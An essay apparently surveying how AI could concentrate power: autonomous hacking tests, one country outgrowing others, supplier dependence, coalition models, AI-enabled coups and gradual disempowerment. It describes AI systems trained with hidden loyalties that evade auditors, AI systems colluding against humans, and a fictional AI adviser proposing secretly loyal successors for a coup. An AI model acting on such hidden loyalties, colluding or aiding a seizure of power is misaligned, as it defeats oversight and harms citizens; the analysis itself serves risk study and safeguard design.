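Several conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold, though they still had no passwords. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. However, the models had no internet access, and the institute regards the results as a minimum for what they can do.

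The change was less abrupt in a second set of tests. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers attacks on real software and hardware, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and neither model solved any challenge in the top category. A more capable model can evidently succeed at some tasks where a weaker one always fails, while only succeeding more often at others. An agent trying to overpower a state would need to succeed at many tasks, including some where its lead only made success more likely.

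These results also compare OpenAI's models only with each other. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's easier network, and the institute has not yet tested models from companies other than OpenAI on the new network.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) and describes the conclusions as tentative.

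When two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them never changes. Davidson's argument needs growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output, and so on. The essay represents this with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t),

where Y0 is the size of the economy at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times the size of the economy, so an economy that is 50% larger also grows 50% faster.

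Suppose one bloc begins with 60% of world output and the rest of the world, which trades only with itself, has 40%. Under this equation, the larger bloc reaches 99% of world output after growing about 200-fold. If the split is 51 to 49, it has to grow about 2,400-fold. Output in the equation becomes infinite at a finite date, which is impossible, so the outcome depends on how much the economies grow before they reach physical limits. A bloc with a narrow majority might reach those limits while its rival is still a serious competitor.

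A country with less than half of world output cannot do this if the others trade with one another, because they then grow as one larger economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, though it and its allies together already have more than half. Davidson points out that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and thinks a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. A share of a quarter cannot rise eightfold, so the comparison has to apply to the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3.

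Breaking off trade would be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. In one of Forethought's examples, a sudden break cuts every country's output to a third. The leader would still produce most of the world's output, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover within two years. Dominance would look cheap only to an agent that cares more about its share of the world than about its income, and that expects its population to put up with the loss.

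Davidson thinks the most serious objection is that followers can copy the leader. The leader has to discover each new technology, while followers can imitate it, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. They can train their own models on the outputs of any AI system the leader sells, and take apart its robots and phones. The leader could refuse to sell, but its companies would lose revenue, and most of the world's factories and workers are abroad. The best place to build a robot designed by an American AI system may be an existing factory in Germany. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. A group that had seized the government might make that effort, and so might a bloc of democracies that wanted to outgrow authoritarian states.

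A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks copying would become much harder once AI systems do all the research, because no human would know the secrets and there would be nobody to bribe or recruit. On this view, even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone, provided the others neither attacked it nor imposed a strong embargo. The argument applies more to leaks from the laboratory than to products, which customers can study however secretive the designer was.

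A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system would have far more resources than any rival that later matched its technology. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

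For a single company the figures are much less favourable. The world's stock of productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company that had somehow acquired $1 trillion of it, and doubled its number of machines every month, would pass the rest of the world in nine months. With a doubling time of one year, Davidson's estimate for the period immediately after AI can do all cognitive work, it would need almost nine years even if nobody else grew. Its monopoly on the best AI would have to last that long. Davidson later thought the company's chances were better, because AI might improve a great deal through software alone before the race to build machines began.

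### When defenders depend on the leader

An agent can also gain power over its rivals by supplying their defences. If AI can find flaws in software, commit subtle fraud and direct armed drones, banks, police forces and armies will need AI that is about as good to protect themselves. Cotra compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals who use cars. If one company's systems are far ahead of all others, only that company's systems can protect adequately against them.

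Governments have begun to use AI in this way on a small scale. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for mistakes in the setup of its own research platform. It found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

This neutralises a power centre at little expense to the supplier, because the customer buys the product that makes it dependent. The supplier needs only a customer that cannot switch and a product that serves the supplier when its interests conflict with the customer's. It does not have to win a contest of the kind Hirshleifer described. Cotra imagines an AI trained to be loyal to a company or its chief executive and then installed throughout the US government, where it would be like a foreign double agent.

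The number of suppliers matters more here than the size of anyone's lead. The institute could use models from several developers and compare their results. A government with three roughly equal suppliers can use one to check another's work and drop any of them. If one supplier is far better than the rest, the checks fail where they matter most, because the weaker systems may not detect what the stronger one has done.

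### What stands in the way

Nuclear weapons are the clearest obstacle to conquest. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay on AI and national security from the *Situational Awareness* series, predicts that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage. To be useful against a nuclear state, though, an advantage has to be almost perfect. Suppose a rival can launch 100 warheads and the leader's defences have a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. There is still about a 63% chance that at least one warhead gets through.

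| Chance of stopping each warhead | Chance of stopping all 100 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

A leader might do better by finding the launchers beforehand or breaking into the systems that control them. It would have to be sure that the attack had worked everywhere, but it could not test the attack properly without revealing it. Preparing the attack would also be dangerous, because a state that expected to lose its deterrent within a year or two would be the declining side in Powell's model, with a reason to act while its weapons still worked.

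Nuclear deterrence protects least against the two slower routes, which avoid war. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war if someone invades, but it can hardly do so because a neighbour's economy is growing too fast or because its own ministries have bought foreign software.

Theft and copying undermine every route to dominance. Someone who steals the leader's model immediately matches its software, but still needs enough chips to run it. The NCSC describes resellers and open models through which capable systems reach people their developers never meant to supply. The very best models may not reach them quickly, though, and a leader in Cotra's scenario might need only a few months.

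Several other countries could resist the leader by withholding their part of the supply chain for advanced chips. The essential steps are spread across the world, and a country that lost access to the machines of the Dutch company ASML would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping data centres and the main parts of the chip industry spread across democratic countries. A supplier loses its leverage once the leader has stockpiled enough chips or can build the missing machines itself. It therefore has to act early, when the danger is still uncertain and a boycott would hurt its own sales.

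Unlike a state, a company has its offices, staff and data centres on the territory of a government that can use police, courts and an army against it. The US government may already have used this power. According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), Washington cut off Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 and was involved in the decision to restore them in July. One blog post is weak evidence that this happened, but few people doubt that a government could cut off a company's models if it noticed the threat in time, though this would be harder if the company's systems ran the government's army.

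A government that intervenes to stop an AI company may still concentrate power. In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader writing as Linch predicted that governments were more likely to nationalise AI companies, fully or in part, than to be overpowered by them. The executive branch would then decide which models to release and what goals they should have. The lead in capability would pass to a government that already had an army, and whoever directed the nationalisation might also use that lead against the rest of the state.

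### Selling what a company uses itself

Cotra proposes a law requiring AI companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. A second proposal would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training the models otherwise. Both would need an outside body to check compliance.

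The sales rule would do most to prevent secret leads. If customers can buy the best model a company has, then rivals and governments know roughly what it can do, can prepare against it and use it for their own defence. Fearon's account of war gives another reason for the rule, because two sides that can measure each other's strength have one less obstacle to a bargain. Followers could also use the leader's model for their own research if the terms of sale allowed it.

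Selling a model to everyone would not equalise computing power, because the company could still run most of the copies itself. If it ran three copies for every one its rivals could afford, and only the number of copies mattered, it would have a 96% share of a contest in which m is 3.

The law would also have to define what counts as the same model. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can, for example, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Both Astra models have that rating. According to Thesis9, OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with safeguards and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users, whom it monitors. If the law covered only the public version, OpenAI would keep the most dangerous abilities for itself and a few customers. If it covered the more permissive one, anyone could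 buy a system able to break into hardened networks. Requiring sale to vetted buyers, including other governments and competing developers, seems better than requiring sale to anyone, though whoever chose the buyers would have considerable power.

Timing is another difficulty. When progress is fast, even a short delay between internal use and sale gives the company exclusive use of a much better model. A rule that allowed no delay would push companies to release models before testing them properly. OpenAI has an alignment evaluation that can block a model before anyone in the company uses it, and a regulator could measure the delay from a checkpoint of that kind. The company might respond by testing more carefully before internal use, which would be welcome, or by calling internal use further testing.

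Cotra considers a more direct remedy, which is to keep several companies at about the same capability. This would be hard to arrange, and it conflicts with the effort to keep AI systems under control, because a company with rivals close behind has less time to spend on safety. Situational Awareness, which favors having a clear leader, also argues that every month of lead matters for safety and that a tight race is the greatest danger. The sales rule creates the same conflict, because helping followers catch up leaves a careful leader less time for safety.

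Faster progress makes this trade-off worse. A company with a three-month lead has at most three months to check a new system before a rival catches up, however fast research is moving. If AI speeds up research tenfold, the company has ten times as much change to check in those three months, while its lead over everyone else equals two and a half years of progress at the earlier pace.

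## When weaker rivals combine against the strongest

A leader that is stronger than each of its rivals may still be weaker than all of them together. Whether they combine depends largely on what each expects to happen after they defeat it, because the winners will then have to deal with one another.

### A model of who survives

The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin worked out this reasoning in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, each player has a fixed amount of power, known to everyone, and any group with more than half of the total can eliminate everyone else at no cost. The survivors divide all income in proportion to their power, so each player wants first to survive and then to have partners with as little combined power as possible. No player can make a binding promise, and after one round of eliminations the survivors can start another, in which a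 group needs more than half of the remaining power.

A player therefore joins a coalition only if the other members will not eliminate it next. Acemoglu and colleagues call a coalition self-enforcing if no smaller group within it could take over and then be safe from further eliminations. The outcome can be found by starting with the smallest groups and working upwards. A single player is self-enforcing, but a pair with unequal power is not, because the stronger member has more than half of the pair's power and can eliminate the weaker. If several self-enforcing coalitions have a majority of the power, the one with the least total power forms, since it gives its members the largest shares.

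Suppose players A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them together have a majority of the 12 units, so they could eliminate the third. But if A and B eliminated C, B would have 4 of the remaining 7 units and would then eliminate A, so A refuses to join B. The weaker member of each of the other pairs refuses for the same reason, so all three players survive.

Adding D, with a power of 10, brings the total to 22, so a majority needs more than 11. D could form a majority with any one of the others, but would then eliminate that partner. Two partners would be no safer, because D would hold a majority even in a group with B and C (10 of 19 units). A, B and C have a majority between them, with 12 units, and already know that they are safe with one another, so they eliminate D. A's share of income then rises from 14% (3 of 22) to 25% (3 of 12).

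If D has a power of 13 instead, the total is 25 and D has a majority alone. It eliminates the other three.

| D's power | Power of A, B and C together | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 12 | A, B and D |
| 10 | 12 | A, B and C |
| 11.9 | 12 | A, B and C |
| 12 | 12 | All four |
| 13 | 12 | D alone |

The others eliminate D if its power is between 5 and 12, so extra power doesn't help it until it passes 12, when it gets everything. An agent in this range has a strong reason to hide its growth or to cross the threshold in a single jump, and its rivals have an equally strong reason to act first. D could also save itself by becoming weaker. If it cut its power to 4.5, C would be the strongest player, and A, B and D would eliminate C. As with the self-restraint that Fearon described, this works only if the others can see that D has really given up the power.

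The economist Gordon Tullock thought that a junta would tend to shrink to one man as its members plotted against each other. In the model the shrinking can stop earlier, because members who would be eliminated next refuse to help with the first elimination. When all players have nearly equal power, groups of one, three, seven or fifteen are stable, and groups of the sizes in between are not. If one member of a group of seven dies, some three of the remaining six have slightly more than half of the power and can safely eliminate the others. An accident can therefore set off a purge among members who previously had no reason to attack each other. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, list the breakdown of a ruler's supporting coalition, along with palace coups, among the internal threats to non-democratic regimes.

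The outcome also depends on how much stronger an attacker must be to win. Suppose weapons favour defence, so that a group needs more than 60% of the total power to eliminate the rest. D would then need more than 18 units to rule alone. But A, B and C, with 12 units out of 22, could no longer remove a D with 10. By the same reasoning as before, A, B and D would eliminate C, since D has just under 60% of the power in that group and could not then eliminate its partners. Secure nuclear forces may similarly protect both weak states from the leader and the leader from a coalition.

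### The balance of power between states

According to balance-of-power theory, states that want to survive will join forces against any state that threatens to dominate them. *The Balance of Power* (Ordeshook, Niou and Rose, 1989) distinguishes two kinds of stability. A system has system stability if no state is in danger of losing its sovereignty, and resource stability if wealth and power shift only because some economies do better than others. States could take provinces from each other for centuries without any of them disappearing, in which case the system would have system stability but not resource stability.

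Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, asked whether self-interest alone could keep every state in existence. In their model, states try to get as much as they can of a divisible resource that also lets them overcome adversaries, and nobody enforces agreements. They concluded that anarchy is stable in at least one world, though an abstract one.

If resources can be divided, a threatened state can save itself by giving some away, an option D lacked before. Suppose D, facing a coalition of the other three, gives 6 of its 10 units to C. C then has 11 of the 22 units, and A, B and D together have the other 11, so neither side can eliminate the other. No state will help C attack a third, because any further gain would give C a majority. D therefore survives, though it has lost most of its power.

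The historical record supports the theory less well. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) compared the theory with the record of systems of states outside modern Europe and found that lasting hegemonies had formed routinely. Hui, who explains why this happened in ancient China, accepts that would-be conquerors face two obstacles. Other states may form an alliance, and expansion becomes more expensive as armies fight further from home and garrison more hostile territory. But conquerors can reduce both obstacles by dividing their opponents and reforming their own administration to raise more soldiers and taxes. A state that has done this needs fewer allies, so it has fewer partners who might claim a share of the spoils or desert it.

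Instead of resisting, smaller states can keep their distance from the victim, declare neutrality, leave the fighting to others, appease the leading state or join it. Each state that joins makes the leader stronger and resistance less promising for the rest.

Rome's conquest of Italy shows how quickly incentives can change. As ACOUP's *Collections* (2023) explains, most states had an interest in opposing the leading power while they could still contain it. Once they had tried and failed, each had an interest in supporting Rome, hoping to survive as a client with some autonomy. Conversely, if the dominant power stumbles, its clients have reason to turn against it at the same moment, which is why some empires with many vassals decline for a long time and then collapse all at once. Unlike D, which eliminates everyone it can, Rome let its clients survive. A leader that spares its rivals can use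 their strength, but it has to stay above the threshold.

### How forager bands restrain would-be rulers

In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, the anthropologist Boehm (1999) surveyed accounts of small groups without a government, both nomadic hunter-gatherers and tribes, for cases in which ordinary members acted against someone who tried to dominate them. He concluded that people are inclined to dominate each other and that nomadic bands stay politically equal because the potential subordinates combine to prevent domination. He calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the rank and file jointly dominate anyone who would otherwise dominate them. The equality he describes is mainly between the adult men who head households, many of whom have authority over their wives.

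The sanctions usually begin with gossip, criticism and ridicule. When a Hadza man in Tanzania tried to persuade others to work for him, the others showed him that they found it funny. A band may also ignore a leader's orders, replace him or move away without him. The Apache leader Geronimo lost followers when his plans became almost suicidal, and the Batek of Malaysia moved away from men who were too belligerent. As a last resort, bands kill the offender, and Boehm found reports of such executions from the Arctic, Australia, Africa and North America. The group often chose a relative to do the killing, so that no one would have to avenge it.

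Several features of band life make this kind of coalition easy to form. Constant gossip gives everyone much the same information about who is becoming dangerous. People act early, when mockery is still enough to restrain him. Hunting weapons narrow the gap between strong and weak, since a Hadza hunter can kill a much stronger man by ambushing him or attacking him while he sleeps. In the model's terms, a single man almost never comes close to outweighing the rest of the band.

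Even so, a dominant man sometimes goes unchecked for a while. If he has already killed several people, or others believe he can kill by sorcery, the first person to speak against him risks being the next victim. Boehm describes a shaman in Greenland who had killed repeatedly and whose intimidated community treated him with great respect. The accounts end before anyone had stopped him. Boehm knew of no nomadic band in which such a man had ruled until his death or passed his power on.

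Boehm himself says the evidence is thin. He read scores of ethnographies to find a few dozen usable reports, could not draw a proper statistical sample, and thought many accounts of executions came from oral tradition. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, show that supposedly egalitarian societies are often unequal in seven respects, including leadership, gender, property and reproduction. They attribute the relative equality that does exist to people pursuing their own status, resources and autonomy, through processes such as sharing food on demand, deciding by consensus and moving elsewhere. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (2026) adds that hierarchy may have been more common among early foragers than the classic theory allows, and cites archaeological signs of inequality, including slavery, on the Pacific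 Northwest coast.

These corrections weaken the idea that humans naturally love equality, but the coalition argument does not depend on it. Acemoglu and colleagues' players restrain the strongest among them purely out of self-interest. A more serious limit on the comparison is that a band can walk away from a bully, while nobody could move away from a ruler who controlled the whole world. Some foragers who settled in permanent villages and stored food became hierarchical, though others did not.

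### Why coalitions fail

The players in the model act as soon as they have a reason to. Real rivals first have to notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out, and a leader may become too strong before they finish. Suppose A, B and C stay at 3, 4 and 5, while D starts at 5. If D grows by 5% a year, it takes about 18 years to match their combined 12, and they can eliminate it at any time before then. If D doubles every year, it takes about 15 months. If the others start to organise only when D reaches 10, they have about three months left. The time available depends on the difference in growth rates, so rivals who grow as fast as the leader keep the opportunity indefinitely.

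Rivals also have difficulty acting early, because a company or state that is still far from dominance has done nothing yet to justify an attack, and they may disagree about whether it ever will. By the time they agree, they may already be too weak to stop it.

Distrust within the coalition can protect the leader even when everybody sees the danger. If C's power rises from 5 to 8 while A, B and D stay at 3, 4 and 10, then A, B and C together have 15 of the 25 units, a larger majority than before. But once D was gone, C would have 8 of the remaining 15 units and would eliminate A and B, so they refuse to join. In the model's solution, A, C and D eliminate B instead. Smaller states face the same commitment problem, now between allies, when the second-ranked power asks them for help against the first, since by helping they may only choose which of the two will rule them. The second power could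 reassure them by limiting its own strength, but that would weaken the coalition.

A leader can also deal with its rivals one at a time. In the original example, D needs only A's neutrality to beat B and C, because together they have 9 units against D's 10. D can then turn on A. If A foresaw this, it would refuse any payment to stay out, but the people who govern A may not share its fate. A minister who can retire abroad with a bribe loses little when the state falls. A government facing an election or a financial crisis may also value relief this year more than independence in ten years. Hui quotes the *Sunzi*, the ancient Chinese manual of war, which advises tempting an enemy who seeks benefit, and Qin did this with its bribes.

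In large coalitions, members may leave the work to others. A, B and C are each indispensable, so none can stay out and hope that the other two will win. If D instead faces twenty states with one unit of power each, any sixteen of them have a majority of the total of 30, so four can stay out of the fight. Every state would like to be among those four. If more than four stay out, the coalition fails, even though all twenty would have preferred to fight and win. Boehm's bands have an easier task, because a few dozen people who meet every day can see who is doing their part.

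### Whether AI would help the weaker side

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies Boehm's idea to AI systems. He proposes that AI systems with different goals, assisted by humans, could band together against any one of them that tried to seize control. He calls such an alliance an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the collective power that keeps order. Hendrycks writes that the alliance would be useless if one agent became stronger than all the rest combined.

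He gives two reasons to worry about reaching that point. First, wealth and power often concentrate heavily at the top, and may do so among AI systems too. Second, weapons make humans more equal in power because every human body is easy to injure, but an AI system with few vulnerabilities might be hard for any coalition to destroy.

AI could still remove some of the usual obstacles to joint action. Systems that monitor chip purchases or data centre construction might detect a dangerous lead earlier. Automated negotiators could work out terms among a hundred governments in days. They could also collect pledges that take effect only when enough others have signed, so no government would have to be the first to oppose a power it fears. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, which models how alliances form in groups of early humans and other apes, offers some support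 for this. It attributes the large levelling coalitions of humans partly to greater awareness of ongoing conflicts, better memory of past ones and more skill in attracting allies. However, the leader would have the same tools, and probably better ones, and could use them to find the coalition member that is cheapest to bribe.

Credible agreements can both help and harm weaker agents. If an AI system could prove to others how it would behave, for example by letting them inspect it, a coalition might hold together despite the distrust described above. But in the first example, A, B and C all survived only because no two of them could trust each other. If A and B could bind themselves, they could eliminate C and share its income. D would also benefit, because it could promise to spare A and form a coalition with 13 of the 22 units. If income were shared proportionally, A would receive 23% in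 this coalition and 25% in the one against D, so D would have to offer A only slightly more than its proportional share. B and C could then raise their offer, and the model no longer predicts who wins.

The greatest danger for humans is that AI systems learn to trust one another. Suppose humans have a power of 2 and three AI systems have 3, 4 and 5. If binding promises are impossible, the humans and the two weaker AI systems eliminate the strongest. The humans then survive because no two of the remaining three can safely remove the third. But if the two remaining AI systems can make a binding agreement, they hold 7 of the remaining 9 units of power and no longer need the humans. Hendrycks recognises this risk of collusion and concludes that the Leviathan must not become fully independent of people, though he doubts that people will have much to offer advanced AI systems.

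The weaker side would therefore benefit most from narrow agreements, such as letting each other verify the size of their computing resources or promising sanctions if anyone exceeds a limit. These help a coalition notice and respond to a growing leader without helping a smaller group inside it take over. Hendrycks argues for building the technical means of cooperation between AI systems early, because unsafe design choices become hard to change later. The internet's designers, for example, did not plan for security, and decades of patches have not fully secured it.

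## How AI could remove a ruler's need for other people's cooperation

A ruler depends on people to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse. Soldiers can decline to shoot, officials can delay an order or tell a newspaper about it, and workers can stay at home. A ruler can easily replace one person who refuses, but may be helpless if thousands refuse at once. AI could do these people's work, so that the ruler's orders would be carried out even if they refused.

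### How soldiers decide whom to obey

Military coups show how much a ruler's position depends on what subordinates expect of one another. To explain why about half of all coups fail, the political scientist Naunihal Singh compiled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. In *Seizing Power*, he treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. He rejects the ideas that it is a battle won by the stronger force or a kind of violent election in which officers back the side they prefer. According to the review in War on the Rocks, people tend to back the side they expect to win. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that they do so because officers can hardly tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

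Suppose, for illustration, that the commander of a small garrison is too minor to affect the result. Joining a coup that succeeds is worth 10 to the commander, and joining one that fails costs 100. Staying loyal costs 50 if the coup succeeds and nothing if it fails. If p is the chance of success, the commander joins when

10p − 100(1 − p) > −50p,

which means when p is above 62.5%. The commander's opinion of the plotters does not appear in the formula, because the same side will win whatever the commander does. Conscience matters only as a reluctance to take part. If that reluctance is worth 16, the threshold rises to 72.5%.

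If every commander reasons like this, a coup will turn out the way everyone expects. Plotters therefore need each commander to believe that the others are about to join. A radio broadcast creates this belief better than private messages do, because every listener knows that the others are listening too. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces this part of the argument to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows. Singh found a strong correlation between success and the plotters' ability to make their control look complete and their victory inevitable. Some of that correlation may arise because plotters with more troops are both more likely to win and better able to look like winners.

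Soldiers' expectations of one another can also protect a government. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, says coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Coups have been common elsewhere. According to Lawfare, Singh counted at least one attempt in 80% of sub-Saharan African countries and 67% of Latin American countries. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* adds that an army that has staged one successful coup is much more likely to try again. The coordination account would predict this, but the poverty or weak institutions that led to the first coup may also persist and lead to another.

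Machines that always obey would change what human officers expect. Suppose ten military units are stationed near the capital and a coup succeeds if at least six join it. The garrison commander thinks each human unit has a 50% chance of joining, independently of the others.

| Machine units certain to obey the plotters | Chance that the coup succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 38% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 64% |
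| 4 | 89% |

Two machine units out of ten are enough to take the commander past the 62.5% threshold. If the officers of the other units reason the same way, they will join too, and success becomes almost certain even though most of the force is still human. Similarly, Forethought notes that some coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening. The same arithmetic applies to a government whose machines can be relied on to resist a coup.

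In one of Forethought's scenarios, a few senior officers stage a coup without robots. Most of the army's officers have come to rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. The senior officers, who have sole access to the best hacking tools, break into the system and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already over, so each officer expects the others to go along.

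### How one person could do without supporters

Forethought's argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots that could replace soldiers. No system was close to this in April 2025, but the British tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that the gap has since narrowed in hacking. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of human-level AI workers, if each needed no more computation than a human brain.

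The head of an institution might acquire an AI workforce loyal to them personally. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, because people would push for the systems to follow the law. But leaders have authority, and each step towards personal loyalty may have a respectable justification. In one example, a company trains AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, after its managers argue that further ethical limits would harm productivity. In another, an army that fears a foreign rival deploys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. These steps could happen without anyone planning a coup, though the examples assume that the AI subordinates would be loyal.

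AI systems might also have a hidden loyalty to someone other than the person they appear to serve. In 2025 researchers could already train models to conceal an aim, but the deception was crude and easy to find. Forethought argues that this could change because few people will be in a position to notice tampering once AI systems do most of the work of building new ones, and because outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing. Since AI systems would help to build their successors, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next, and it might have been introduced years before an army tested the systems it was buying.

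Finally, a few people might have capabilities that nobody else can use. This could happen if one company gets ahead of the others, or if access narrows inside a single company. Employees now use the strongest models some months before the public does. Companies will probably restrict models further as they become more dangerous, but a chief executive or head of state may be able to demand an exemption by citing productivity or national security. Once AI does the research, the researchers who now need access may lose it, or lose their jobs.

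Forethought combines all of this in a fictional scenario. In 2030 the US government merges advanced AI development into a single effort, Project Prometheus, leaving no competing developer to check its work. The project's head, Nathan Reeves, has very broad authority. Once he has a system that can improve itself, he gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He then begins to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology. His AI adviser, which nobody else can consult, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and he agrees. Outside organisations test the systems and find nothing, because the project has become more capable than they are. The armed forces buy drones, tanks and communication networks that run on these systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and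 declares himself head of state.

Reeves does not start out wanting to rule. At each stage he removes people who might obstruct what he regards as responsible management, until nobody is left who can obstruct anything he does. By the time the generals object, he no longer needs soldiers. The researchers could have stopped him most easily, because he needed them at the beginning and they would have seen their colleagues being replaced.

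The scenario is least convincing at its beginning and end. At the beginning, the government has to let one official dismiss dozens of research teams without asking who will supervise their replacements. At the end, robots around the White House give Reeves control of the capital, but the people who run tax offices, courts, state governments and power stations can refuse to work for him unless AI has replaced them too. Such a coup is therefore more dangerous in a country that has already automated much of its civilian work.

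### When work and taxes stop giving people leverage

Automation could weaken ordinary people even if nobody attempted a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served human interests reasonably well only because they needed human participation. If machines outcompete people in nearly every role, that need disappears. Managers and officials come under pressure to replace people with AI, and those who resist lose out to those who do not, so the process does not require a conspiracy or AI systems that seek power.

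80,000 Hours points out that governments have a financial reason to look after their citizens, since healthy and contented people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. Suppose a year of schooling costs the state 100 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by 500. With a tax rate of 30%, the state gets back 150, so it profits even if it doesn't care about the pupil. If automation cuts the gain in earnings to 100, the state gets back 30 and loses 70. It may still pay for the school, but only because voters insist or because it thinks it should.

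Strikes also put less pressure on a government that relies less on taxing people's work. If those taxes provide 80% of its revenue, a strike that stops half of all work cuts revenue by 40%. If they provide 10%, the same strike cuts revenue by 5%, and the government can wait it out. Strikes would put even less pressure on the government if machines could do the strikers' jobs.

Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments to become less accountable when they live on oil or minerals instead of taxes. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive the change. But an oil state still needs people to work as teachers, police officers and soldiers, and a fully automated state might not.

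People could lose their influence without becoming poor. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar imagines an America that still holds elections, where the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a small group decides foreign policy, investment and much of what people hear and believe. Like the Saudi citizens Meng and colleagues described, these voters would have a share of the wealth but no way to enforce their claim to it.

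Such voters could still vote, but an election removes a government only if officials count the ballots honestly and soldiers refuse to help a loser stay in office. Elections have therefore depended partly on officials' and soldiers' ability to refuse orders, which automation threatens. According to Qureshi's summary of the interview, Hadshar also doubts that checks and balances, which developed over centuries at human speed, would work against vast AI workforces acting much faster.

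Lionel Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes a more hopeful possibility, in which cheap AI lets citizens check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' earlier statements. Doing this now takes time and expertise. Easier checking would help people notice that they were losing power and act while their work still gave them leverage. It would help much less once that leverage was gone, because citizens who know exactly what the government is doing may still have nothing it needs that they could withhold.

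### How likely each route is

Few people have tried to estimate how likely these possibilities are. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter, gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would put the overall risk at about 11.5%, plus whatever risk they saw in other cases.

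Most of the estimated risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government would probably notice its growing power and could intervene.

These figures combine one person's judgements with a simple model whose inputs are themselves more detailed guesses, and the ranges are wide. They are most useful for showing where the author thinks the danger lies. A plausible reason for the pattern is that a head of government already commands an army and needs AI only to make sure that it obeys, while a company head has the AI but must still acquire or build an army without being stopped.

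The 8% figure may be too low if governments come to depend on a leading company for their defence, as Cotra fears, because they might then rely on the company's own systems to monitor it.

### Safeguards that restore the power to refuse

The most direct remedy is to give machines some of the independence that soldiers and officials have. Forethought recommends training AI systems to obey the law even when they are ordered to break it, and more speculatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens. It also wants AI systems to alert independent parties if anyone asks for help with a coup. In Singh's terms, the alert may matter more than the refusal, because other people would learn from it that the plotters' control is incomplete.

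The law is often unclear in a constitutional crisis, and Forethought sees a danger in each of three ways an AI system could then decide what to do. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those writers gain hidden power. If it defers to a committee or court, the few people on it could use the AI to stage a coup. Today no army would obey a supreme court that announced it was taking over the government, but machines trained to defer to the court might. If the AI interprets the text for itself, someone may find a loophole that no human would take seriously. Forethought advises putting a very large amount of effort into testing systems on strange and controversial cases in advance.

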